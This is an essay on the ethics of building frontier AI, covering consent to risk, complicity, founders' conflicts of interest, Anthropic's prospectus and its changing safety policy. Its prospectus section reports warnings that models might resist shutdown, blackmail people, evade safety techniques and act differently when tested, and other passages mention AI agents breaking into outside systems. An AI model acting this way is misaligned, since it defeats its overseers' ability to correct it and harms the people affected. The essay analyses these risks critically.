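If AI's cures add five years to people's lives, a 75-year-old with 10 years left gains expected years of life as long as the chance of disaster is below 33 per cent. A child with 75 years left gains only if it is below about 6 per cent. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). At those odds, the gamble would lengthen the 75-year-old's expected life but shorten the child's. The five-year figure is hypothetical, and people care about more than their own lifespan, but a founder who points to cures still has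 to explain why a healthy child should accept the same odds as a dying patient.

A better reply for founders is that the danger already exists. If a bus driver faints, a passenger who grabs the wheel doesn't need the others' permission, even though he might crash. The comparison fails if the company is adding a danger of its own. It also works only while there is no time to ask the other passengers, and AI companies have had more than ten years to seek permission.

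Governments offer the closest thing to asking everyone for consent. Amodei has asked for a law under which the American government could block the release of a dangerous model. President Trump has dismissed the talk of danger as a "HOAX", according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026). An elected government has therefore heard the warning and let the companies continue. But consent is weak when the person giving it doesn't believe in the risk, and the American government can't consent for people who don't vote in its elections, such as Australians.

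### Complicity in what others would do anyway

In February 1945 hundreds of British and American bombers destroyed the centre of Dresden and killed about 25,000 people. If any one crew had stayed at home, the city would still have burned. The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz uses the raid in *Complicity* (2000) to argue that people are accountable for a harm they intentionally help to cause, whether or not their own part made a difference. On this view, proving that others would build AI anyway doesn't excuse the people who build it.

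The companies can answer that bomber crews had one plan and one commander, whereas AI developers compete with one another. Derek Parfit considers people with no common plan in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his example, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Neither makes him worse off than he would otherwise have been, but Parfit says each acts wrongly, because together they kill him. He defines such a group as the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently.

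This gives a careful developer a possible defence. If a disaster could be prevented by only the reckless companies stopping, the careful one isn't part of the group responsible. But this defence works only if its own models wouldn't have caused the disaster and its presence didn't make the others more reckless. Anthropic can't take the first condition for granted now that its models have broken into three organisations' systems, and mathematical models of AI races cast doubt on the second.

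Complicity doesn't always settle what to do, either. After the Rwandan genocide of 1994, more than a million people fled to camps in neighbouring countries, where the men who had organised the killing took control and diverted aid to rebuild their forces. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity, concluded that it was helping murderers and withdrew towards the end of the year. Other sections stayed into 1995 to treat patients. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), which discusses the camps, Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin argue that contributing to a wrong always counts against an action, but that enough good can outweigh it. They also ask how much the help contributes to the wrong and whether the helper shares the wrongdoer's purpose.

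An AI company has a weaker case than the doctors who stayed, because it builds and sells the same kind of system as its rivals. Its safety researchers, judged separately from the company, are more like the doctors.

### Choosing a lesser evil and helping to make it necessary

Hannah Arendt wrote in 1964 about officials who had kept their posts in Nazi Germany and claimed they were preventing something worse. She warned that "those who choose the lesser evil forget very quickly that they chose evil". AI companies are not comparable to that regime, but her point applies to milder cases. Someone who compares each step only with a worse alternative can end up doing things they would never have agreed to at the start.

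Many philosophers, including Jeff McMahan, also think that harming innocent people as the lesser evil is justified only if it prevents much more harm than it causes. A company that lowered the chance of disaster from 11 per cent to 10 might satisfy the decision rule and still fail this test, especially if its own models accounted for part of the remaining risk.

A company that defends its work as a necessary evil may have helped make it necessary. A captain who overloads his ship may be right to throw the cargo overboard in a storm, but he still owes its owners an explanation and probably money. Hindustan Times reported that Anthropic told investors a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models is "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development". OpenAI and Google could say the same, and each company's releases are the reason the others can't slow down.

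A founder may argue that everyone ought to stop building AI, that not everyone will, and that it is therefore best to build carefully. This reasoning is odd because the prediction that not everyone will stop is partly a prediction about what the founder will do. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargeter's "Oughts, Options, and Actualism" (1986) describes a similar case. Professor Procrastinate is the best person to review a book, but if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never finish, while somebody else would write a decent review. Jackson and Pargeter think he should decline. Other philosophers object that this excuses him because of a failing he could correct.

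The founders' best reply is that people today should not suffer for how the race began. If a careful company now reduces the danger, it would be perverse for it to withdraw to punish itself for earlier mistakes. This is convincing, but the company, like the captain, would still owe something for its part in creating the problem. The obvious way to make amends is to work for an agreement that would end the need for the lesser evil. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as committing Anthropic only to embedded evaluators and leaving any other slowing until the whole industry joins in.

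### A risk whose denial makes the founders rich

All these objections assume that founders estimate the danger fairly, but founders are badly placed to do so. In 1993 the political philosopher Dennis Thompson defined a conflict of interest as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest, such as money, tends to influence someone's judgement about what ought to come first. The definition doesn't require proof of bad faith. Even an honest judge doesn't hear a case involving a company whose shares she owns.

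Anthropic's seven founders held shares worth about $99 billion at the last price before the listing (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). They have promised to give away 80 per cent, which was worth $112 billion at the offer price (KSL, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). That leaves about $28 billion, or an average of $4 billion each. The prospectus calls the pledge voluntary and revocable, and the value of the gift depends on the share price (Canelakes, 2026, *Voluntary, revocable*). A founder who keeps the promise would be less greedy than most billionaires but would still have a reason to want the shares to rise, because the charities would benefit.

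A financial stake can push founders to play the danger down, but critics such as Sacks think that frightening claims also make the product look powerful. If both pressures exist, the most profitable estimate is of a danger large enough to impress but small enough to justify carrying on. The founders' estimates lie in that range, which is also where their argument for building is strongest. The estimates may still be correct, but people without shares in the companies should check them.

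### What Anthropic told its investors

A draft of Anthropic's prospectus that Reuters saw in September 2026 had 261 pages, with about 80 on risk factors and 48 describing the business. In the version Anthropic made public on 26 October, the risks took up 93 of 335 pages, CBS News reported. SpaceX, which owns xAI, had devoted about 38 of 277 pages to risks before it listed in June, by Hindustan Times' count.

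Anthropic warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that some of the concern came from "within our organization", Nolan reported. It said its models might resist being shut down or try to blackmail people, and might improve faster than it could evaluate and protect them. The models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, so Anthropic's ability to measure whether they were aligned "may decline". They may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which Anthropic called a significant limit on its ability to assess safety.

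The length of the risk section is a poor measure of the company's candour. American companies have to disclose serious risks before selling shares, and investors can sue them for leaving one out, so lawyers have every reason to list everything. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) includes word counts for several companies' risk sections. Anthropic's had 69,800 words and Meta's had 15,600, but the one from Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, had 50,400.

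The company's description of the danger is more revealing. Mowshowitz complains that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, and tries to sound as much like a normal company as it can. A risk section encourages this because its purpose is to tell investors what could hurt the business. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes a passage about models developing too quickly for adequate safeguards, which ends by saying that this "could adversely affect our business".

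The $1.5 trillion valuation can't show how seriously investors took these warnings. If AI killed everyone, Anthropic's shareholders would lose no more than holders of government bonds. Investors therefore have little reason to pay less for the shares because of the risk of extinction, although they do have reason to worry about lawsuits.

Disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't remove its effects either. In an experiment that Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published in 2005, people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was too high. They exaggerated more when they had to reveal this incentive, and the guessers didn't discount their advice enough. The researchers suggested that advisers may feel freer to mislead people they have warned. Anthropic's investors should be careful not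 to treat a frank prospectus as a sign that the company's judgement is sound.

The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) points out that the company can't assure shareholders it will achieve its stated purpose of benefiting humanity. Shareholders could at least read that warning before choosing to buy, while the rest of humanity got the same warning but had no choice about taking the risk.

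### Insincerity, self-deception or honest error

In "The Ethics of Belief" (1877), the mathematician William Clifford described a shipowner who was about to send emigrants to sea in an old ship that had often needed repairs. The owner had doubts about the ship, but he stifled his suspicions of the builders and told himself that it had survived many voyages. By the time it left, he sincerely believed it was safe. It sank, and he collected the insurance. Clifford argued that the man's sincerity didn't excuse him, because he had no right to believe the ship was safe on the evidence he had. In Clifford's view, he would have been just as guilty if it had arrived safely.

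The shipowner deceived himself, which is different from lying or making an honest mistake. People who argue about AI founders often overlook self-deception because they ask only whether the founders mean what they say.

| | What the leader believes | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Insincerity | In private, something different from his public statements | Internal messages or testimony that contradict what he tells the public |
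| Self-deception | What he says, but only because he has avoided the evidence against it | He accepts reassuring results quickly and argues with alarming ones; he relaxes a standard just as his models are about to fail it |
| Honest error | What he says, after looking at the evidence fairly | He states in advance what would change his mind, and acts on it; outsiders with nothing to gain see the same evidence and agree with him |

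There is good evidence that Anthropic's people believe in the danger. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, wrote in September that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", according to The State of AI. This was shortly before the company tried to sell shares to the public. The warnings have also cost money. Hindustan Times reported that the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $600 billion in two days after Amodei's September essay, though it recovered after he and Altman stressed that pacing wouldn't mean investing less.

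Self-deception is harder to rule out. In the same post, Hubinger wrote that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Amodei believes that people can build AI safely. Both can be true, since researchers may find a plan in time, but Amodei's fortune depends on their finding one. Anthropic also dropped its pledge to pause unilaterally in February 2026, as its models grew more dangerous. An outsider would need to see the internal discussion to know whether the company had a good reason or was rationalizing.

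Amodei has publicly changed his mind about pacing and acted on it, which supports the view that any error he is making is an honest one. He would be even more convincing if he named the test results that would make him stop.

The same test applies to other leaders. Altman cited safety as his reason for not taking OpenAI public in 2026, and staying private removes one incentive for now. Zuckerberg and Huang deny that the danger is extreme and would lose a lot of money if governments disagreed, so they too have a conflict of interest.

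### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of academics, campaigners and technology executives published a single paragraph titled *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build such AI first. They say the company uses a reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public, although it has quietly weakened its promises and lobbied for rules that suit it. They conclude that it "is not a safe AI company" and call on people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

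The first signatories included the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. By 24 November more than 1,000 people had signed, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The newsletter says the Center for AI Safety led the statement, but the center's own press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), says only that the organisation joined the coalition.

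The signatories disagree about almost everything else. Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development under the name Beff Jezos, signed beside Joep Meindertsma, the founder of the campaign group PauseAI. Their agreement suggests that people can object to Anthropic's branding whatever they think of AI's dangers, but Verdon and Meindertsma would give the company opposite advice about what to do next. Kutz and McMahan also signed, but the statement doesn't draw on their philosophical work, and they may not have signed for the reasons given in their books.

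The charge that Anthropic is racing has the most support in the company's own words. Mint reported that the prospectus describes a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next, and that Claude was writing more than 90 per cent of the company's code in September. Mowshowitz says the company expects to lose to its rivals without this cycle. Tegmark told The National that Anthropic's leaders warn of extinction in public and boast of their "competitive advantage" in private. But the company published both the warning and the boast in the same document, so it is hard to accuse it of hiding either, and any contradiction is in the strategy itself.

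The other charges need to be checked against the company's record. Anthropic published the policy that dropped the pause pledge, so it is debatable whether it did so "quietly". The Center for AI Safety also alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York, which Amodei says the company helped to pass.

Anthropic didn't immediately respond to The National. The closest it had come to an answer was in September, when a spokesperson responding to a different critic said the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. That doesn't meet the objection, because a company can have the best safeguards in a dangerous industry and still not be safe.

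A better defence would be that the signatories punished the wrong company. They said they singled out Anthropic because it alone presents itself as an AI safety company. But if the most open company attracts the most criticism, others may say less about the dangers. The signatories could reply that a company that profits from a reputation for safety should expect people to check whether it deserves one.

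Critics can also have conflicts of interest. Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI, now runs another AI company. xAI named Dan Hendrycks, the head of the Center for AI Safety, as an adviser when it launched in 2023. A reader who discounts Amodei's judgement because of his interests should consider his accusers' interests too, though these ties don't make their charges false.

### The charge that the warnings are marketing

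David Sacks makes nearly the opposite complaint, that Anthropic exaggerates the danger for gain. In May 2025 he said that loss of control and mass unemployment were legitimate worries but that people were hyping them "up to a level that there's simply no evidence for". He suspected an agenda, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). By October he was calling it regulatory capture.

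Sacks's argument became more specific in August 2026, when Amodei and Hassabis backed a body to test models before release, patterned on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. Sacks said the body would really answer to the government. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted that models would wait in line while China overtook the United States.

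Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research company PitchBook, thinks the commercial benefit comes earlier. He told the Associated Press that the largest companies attract investors and chip suppliers by presenting themselves as the safest bet, which builds "a wall or a moat" against smaller competitors. Such a company would gain from warnings even if no law passed. Wilcox (2026) adds in *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*, a November column for The Blaze, that Anthropic gains when officials distrust open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because it sells access to closed ones.

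Parts of this are plausible. Testing costs about the same for a small company as for a large one, so a rule that covered every developer would hurt start-ups most. But a rule that applied only to the most powerful models would mainly burden Anthropic and its largest rivals. To test the charge of capture, a reader can check who a proposed rule covers, what it would cost Anthropic, and who appoints the testers. Conrad Stosz, who used to run the federal agency that tests AI models, told the Associated Press that the companies wanted to set their own auditing rules and choose their own evaluators, not get more oversight from that agency. This is better evidence for Sacks's suspicion than the tone of Amodei's essays.

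The timing of events counts against the marketing theory. Legg was calling AI the century's greatest risk in 2011, before DeepMind had a product to sell. Hubinger and other employees also repeat the warnings even though they might put off their company's customers. An Anthropic spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had been calling for regulation for several years. Sacks made his remark about the lack of evidence a year before agents from several companies broke into outside systems.

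Sacks shares some of this fear. He has said his biggest worry is a company training a superintelligence to see itself as a new species that may reject human instructions, which he called "a recipe for Frankenstein". His disagreement with Anthropic is therefore partly about which company to fear.

Other critics worry about harms that already exist. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of extinction draws attention away from the use of AI to kill people in war. This could be true even if every warning were sincere and correct.

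### Joining, staying or resigning

An employee decides only whether to lend Anthropic or OpenAI their skill and reputation in exchange for some influence over what it does, not whether the company should exist. It matters whether someone else would take the job anyway, as it did for the chemist George, but the other objections matter too. A researcher who thinks the company is doing wrong takes part in that wrong, though they may still do enough good to justify staying.

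The philosopher Joe Carlsmith was unusually open about this choice when he joined Anthropic in November 2025. He wrote that companies like Anthropic were building technology with a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic was not immune to his concerns about its rivals. He took the job anyway, to work on the character and values of its models. The careers charity 80,000 Hours recommends some jobs at frontier developers, particularly in safety, but is wary of those that mainly advance capabilities. It also warns that pay and colleagues can change what a person believes.

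Jacob Coxon came to the opposite conclusion after three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic. When he resigned in September 2026, he wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Huamani, *Gambling with our lives*, 2026). He said the fear was not a "marketing stunt". He thought staff at OpenAI hadn't fully understood the stakes. He wrote that staff at Anthropic had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would act as responsibly (Fortune, 2026). He urged other researchers to think twice about their work and to consider using "this moment to call for different conditions" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

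Coxon had tried speaking up from inside first. He signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the letter that employees of frontier developers published in July. akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list of signatories on 28 July:

| Employer | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 |
| OpenAI | 330 |
| Google | 191 |
| Meta | 62 |
| All others | 18 |
| Total | 1,134 |

The signatories included Amodei, Kaplan, Pachocki and Meta's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Signing took little courage at Anthropic, whose chief executive also signed, but probably more at Meta, where Zuckerberg rejects the alarm. Of the signatories, 267 stayed anonymous, which suggests that many thought signing could harm them. Because the statement was a request to the government, signing it did not require anyone to change their own work.

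The economist Albert Hirschman called these two responses "voice" and "exit" in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Voice works better when the people complaining could credibly leave. But exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most about a problem tend to leave first.

Both effects appeared at OpenAI in 2024. Jan Leike, who led its research with Sutskever on controlling superintelligence, resigned in May and wrote that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI broke up their team, and Leike joined Anthropic, so his departure strengthened a rival more than it changed OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who also left that spring, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. After Vox reported on the agreements, OpenAI said it would not enforce them. Kokotajlo's exit worked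 because he gave up something valuable, had a specific complaint and got it into the news.

Coxon's departure was harder to link to a specific change. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, two current Anthropic employees agreed with him, and Senator Sanders cited them when he promised a bill to pause AI development. Amodei published his essay on pacing within days. But Anthropic had already asked for the option of a pause in June, and the attack on Hugging Face was still in the news, so nobody can say how much Coxon contributed. According to the Associated Press, the companies saw his post as a chance to present themselves as cautious leaders. Kokotajlo, who had advised Coxon before he resigned, told the agency that all the talk was a way to "dissipate and redirect this political will".

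People who stay can point to their own successes. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September because of concerns its researchers had raised, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who had signed the July statement, said the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authority. But OpenAI's staff also let the test behind the Hugging Face attack continue after the June alert, so staying helps only if people are willing to object.

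James Thomson, who resigned from the American government in 1966 over the Vietnam War, described the "effectiveness trap" in a 1968 article for The Atlantic. Officials kept quiet about one bad decision to preserve their influence over the next one, which might matter more, and there was always a next one. An AI safety researcher who believes the decisive moment is still ahead has the same reason to keep quiet today.

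Money makes it harder for staff to act on their objections. KSL reported that many Anthropic employees can't sell most of their shares until the spring of 2027, and that many of them will become millionaires when they do. Staff therefore have a smaller version of the founders' conflict of interest, at the time when their objections might matter most.

Someone weighing an offer can prepare before shares and friendships make it harder to leave. The most useful precaution is to write down which decisions would be reason enough to resign, and show the list to a friend outside the company. It also helps to keep enough savings to leave, and to ask current staff what happened the last time someone tried to stop a test or a release. A capabilities researcher needs a stronger reason to join than a safety researcher does, because capabilities work adds directly to the danger. The safety researcher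 should still ask whether the company will publish the results or mainly use them to release its next model sooner.

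## Reading a voluntary safety commitment

Someone who accepts the case for building AI still has to decide how far to rely on the builders' promises. The most detailed promises are in the companies' safety frameworks, which are sets of if-then rules. The company names a dangerous ability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and explains how it will find out whether a model has it. It also lists the safeguards it will add if so, and says who will decide. In the strictest version, the company promises to stop training or releasing models until the safeguards are ready.

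Some laws now require these documents, but the companies still write the contents. The easiest way to judge a framework is to follow one capability threshold through the whole procedure.

### One threshold, from definition to publication

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, and one concerns misaligned AI in positions where it could do great damage. The fourth, automated research and development, is meant to identify the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. Anthropic told investors in November that it had reached this threshold.

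Under the policy, Anthropic reaches the threshold if its models become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. It also reaches the threshold if its AI starts to improve at twice the normal rate, automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling, and the trend seems likely to speed up further.

Anthropic explains doubling with an example. Suppose that in a normal year a developer triples both the computing power it uses and the efficiency of its methods, a ninefold gain. A developer moving at twice that rate would make two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). The normal rate is the higher of the rate Anthropic would have expected without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has sustained without that help.

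The comparison therefore depends on an estimate of what would have happened without AI. In July Anthropic also decided that the threshold would not count as crossed if AI sped up research but a slowdown elsewhere kept overall progress level. It admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

No single test can show whether the company has crossed the threshold. One important measure is an index that combines many tests of ability. In November, METR reported that scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* These scores lag behind the research, because a model can be tested only after the work behind it is done. Anthropic therefore also counts a doubling that it expects but has not yet seen.

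In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version of the same report, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). METR read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the factor-of-two threshold.

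On 9 November Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though Anthropic was uncertain. The next day it told investors that the company had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other about a trend. But nobody outside Anthropic can check the forecast, because it is confidential.

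Crossing the threshold triggers the safeguards in the middle column below. The right-hand column lists what Anthropic thinks every developer should be able to show at that point.

| Danger | What Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals | What it recommends for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of a model | Ambitious security research | A strong argument that even thieves backed by a leading state couldn't use the model to cause a catastrophe |
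| Misuse by insiders | Records of all critical development work, which AI searches for suspicious behaviour | A strong argument that even malicious staff with full access, including the chief executive, would gain little help |
| The model's own aims | Systematic alignment assessments | A strong argument that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself |
| Misuse by customers | In-house testers who beat outside bug hunters at getting round safeguards | A strong argument that customers are not much more likely to cause a catastrophe |

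Anthropic can do everything in the middle column while it trains its next model. Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that these measures guard against theft, misuse and bad behaviour, but not against the main danger of automated research, which is that capabilities grow too fast for anyone to keep up.

The promises to wait are in an appendix, and they depend on competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no rival will soon have a comparable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If every rival with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until it matches them. Mowshowitz points out that the appendix omits the most likely case, in which a close rival takes fewer precautions. Amodei describes a race in which American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart"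 (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The promise that applies when Anthropic is ahead would therefore seldom take effect.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is good enough and what to do next. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body meant to protect the company's mission. The board and the Trust have to approve the decision only if it relies heavily on the argument that rivals pose the same risks anyway. An extra check makes sense here because that argument is the easiest to abuse.

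The company has no formal procedure for waiving a safeguard, but it hardly needs one because it can interpret and change the policy itself. The Responsible Scaling Officer decides what the policy means. To change the text, the officer and the chief executive propose a new version, and the board approves it after consulting the Trust. The Trust can object to a change but can't veto it.

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and discloses where it has removed information. At least 200 employees see the full version. Once a model crosses the automated R&D threshold, an outside reviewer must also read the full version if the public one leaves out something important. The Trust approves the reviewer, who must have no financial interest in Anthropic and may publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information.

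Earlier reviewers had less freedom. Anthropic had the right to veto or edit the *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote for METR, though it changed none of their conclusions. It did remove material from METR's later study of how fast the company was moving, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which says that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that the details were commercially sensitive and would show rivals how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Not helping rivals go faster is a real safety reason, but a company with something to hide would give the same explanation.

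Anthropic disclosed that it had crossed the threshold in an amendment to its share prospectus. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages.

### Four questions for any promise

The same exercise works on other companies' frameworks, and on a single sentence in a speech. It comes down to four questions:

1. Is the promise precise enough to be broken?
2. Can an outsider tell whether the company kept it?
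3. Does it hold whatever rivals do?
4. What does it cost the company to rewrite it?

A safety promise is too vague if a company spokesperson could always deny breaking it. Anthropic's first policy required tests every three months. In October 2024 the company admitted that it had finished one set three days late, and its policy page still records the delay (Anthropic, 2026). It could admit such a trivial lapse only because the rule included a number. The revised policy allowed six months. A promise to make a "strong argument" includes no number, so nobody could show that Anthropic had narrowly missed it.

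A precise promise can still be impossible to check. If a company promises that no single employee can copy a model, for example, outsiders would have to take its word for it. A promise is easier to check when it produces evidence, such as a dated document or a review by someone who is free to disagree in public.

A safety commitment can be unilateral, meaning it applies whatever competitors do, or conditional on their actions. The condition is often in a footnote or an appendix. Words such as "marginal", "landscape" and "uniquely" are worth searching for, because companies use them to compare their own risks with those of their rivals.

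How hard it is to change a promise depends on who has to agree, how much notice the company must give, and whether anyone can sue or resign over the change. A promise that a company can replace overnight is mainly a statement of its current intentions. That is useful to know, but it offers little of the protection against a change of mind that people usually want from a promise.

### The rise and fall of Anthropic's pause pledge

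Anthropic's September 2023 policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own required safeguards. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic's change log describes this as "our commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

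The pledge had exceptions from the beginning. The 2023 text allowed Anthropic to loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards a catastrophe. The October 2024 version added a broader exception in a footnote. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer crossed a threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. It promised that it would then acknowledge the danger publicly and press the American government to regulate. Most people who cited the pledge left out these exceptions.

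Later versions also removed some of the detail. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced tests specified in advance with a general case that a model was far enough from the threshold. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level before building models that reached the level below. In May 2025, the month it first activated the ASL-3 safeguards, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic gave a reason for each change. For example, it argued that the dangers behind ASL-3 came mainly from large numbers of users, and that few employees would be able to steal a model.

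By early 2026 Anthropic was approaching a lower research threshold, for AI that could do the work of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February it wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling it out confidently was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy and dropped the lower threshold. This looks bad, though Anthropic kept the threshold's main safeguard. Crossing the old threshold would have obliged the company to publish an argument that its models were not pursuing aims of their own, and every risk report must now cover that subject.

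On the day the rewrite appeared, Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for it. The tests had proved much more ambiguous than the company expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but it couldn't show that they were dangerous either. Government action had been slow, and the US government had shifted its focus to competitiveness. A company might also be unable to reach the highest levels of security alone. Anthropic quoted a report in which the research organisation RAND called protecting a model from the most capable states "currently not possible".

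The most important reason was competition. Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It kept its recommendations for the whole industry, but added that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It had considered defining the higher levels so they would be easy to meet, but rejected this as contrary to the policy's purpose.

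In place of the pledge, Anthropic introduced the risk reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals on which it grades itself in public. The goals are "not hard commitments", but some are quite specific. One was to find, by January 2027, as many ways round its biological and chemical weapons safeguards as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* marks this goal as completed on 6 October, almost three months early. A public goal can therefore have some of the effect of a promise. But this goal was about building a safeguard, which a company is much more likely to want than a delay.

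Critics responded harshly to the rewrite. Mowshowitz wrote that people had relied on the old pledge when making important decisions, and that under the new policy a company only has to convince itself: "They promise make a good argument. They decide what is a good argument." He would have accepted changes to the details, but thought the policy should at least have required Anthropic to stay physically able to pause. The Center for AI Safety's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* described a vicious circle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, and faster development becomes the reason to loosen them again.

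Anthropic admitted that the situation it feared, in which it would have to pause while reckless rivals continued, "has not yet arisen". Critics take this to mean that it gave up the pledge before keeping it required any sacrifice. The company could answer that changing the policy early was more honest than waiting until a valuable model was ready for release. Both points are fair, but the early change also meant that nobody would learn whether Anthropic would have kept its word.

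Anthropic's behaviour since then suggests that it can afford a short pause. The policy didn't oblige it to delay training its next model, but it did so anyway, and promised to wait longer than six weeks if safety work was not far enough along by January. Its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise may have had other causes, and six weeks is much less than the open-ended pause that the old pledge could have required. But investors didn't treat the delay as a disaster, which weakens the argument that the company couldn't afford to promise any pause.

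### How the industry's frameworks score

By one measure, Anthropic's framework was the strongest in the industry two months before the rewrite. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the frameworks of 12 companies with practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that promotes risk management for AI. They scored each company on 65 weighted criteria and published a quotation and a reason for each score.

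Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and Cohere, a Canadian developer, came last with 8. The median was 18. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score an imaginary company would get if it matched the best of the 12 on each criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides, and who checks them | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: which safeguards the company will use | 21% | 54% |
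| Identification: which dangers it looks for | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis: how it measures them and how much it accepts | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The gap is widest in governance, where a company could improve most by copying its competitors. Appointing a risk officer or letting internal auditors review safety decisions requires no new science. But the median score for having a senior risk officer was zero, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

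Every company scored below 25 per cent for stating how much risk it would accept. Most wrote that they "may consider" pausing or would act "as appropriate", and several measured their risks against those of competitors. The researchers concluded that the frameworks were more useful for improving a company's own risk management than for holding it to account.

A low score doesn't show that a company behaves badly, because the researchers graded only what it had written. They checked whether each commitment was there without assessing its quality, and admitted that scoring involved judgement. Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the study, had also helped design the standard they used. Anthropic's 34 per cent is for the old text, which still included the pause pledge.

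### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

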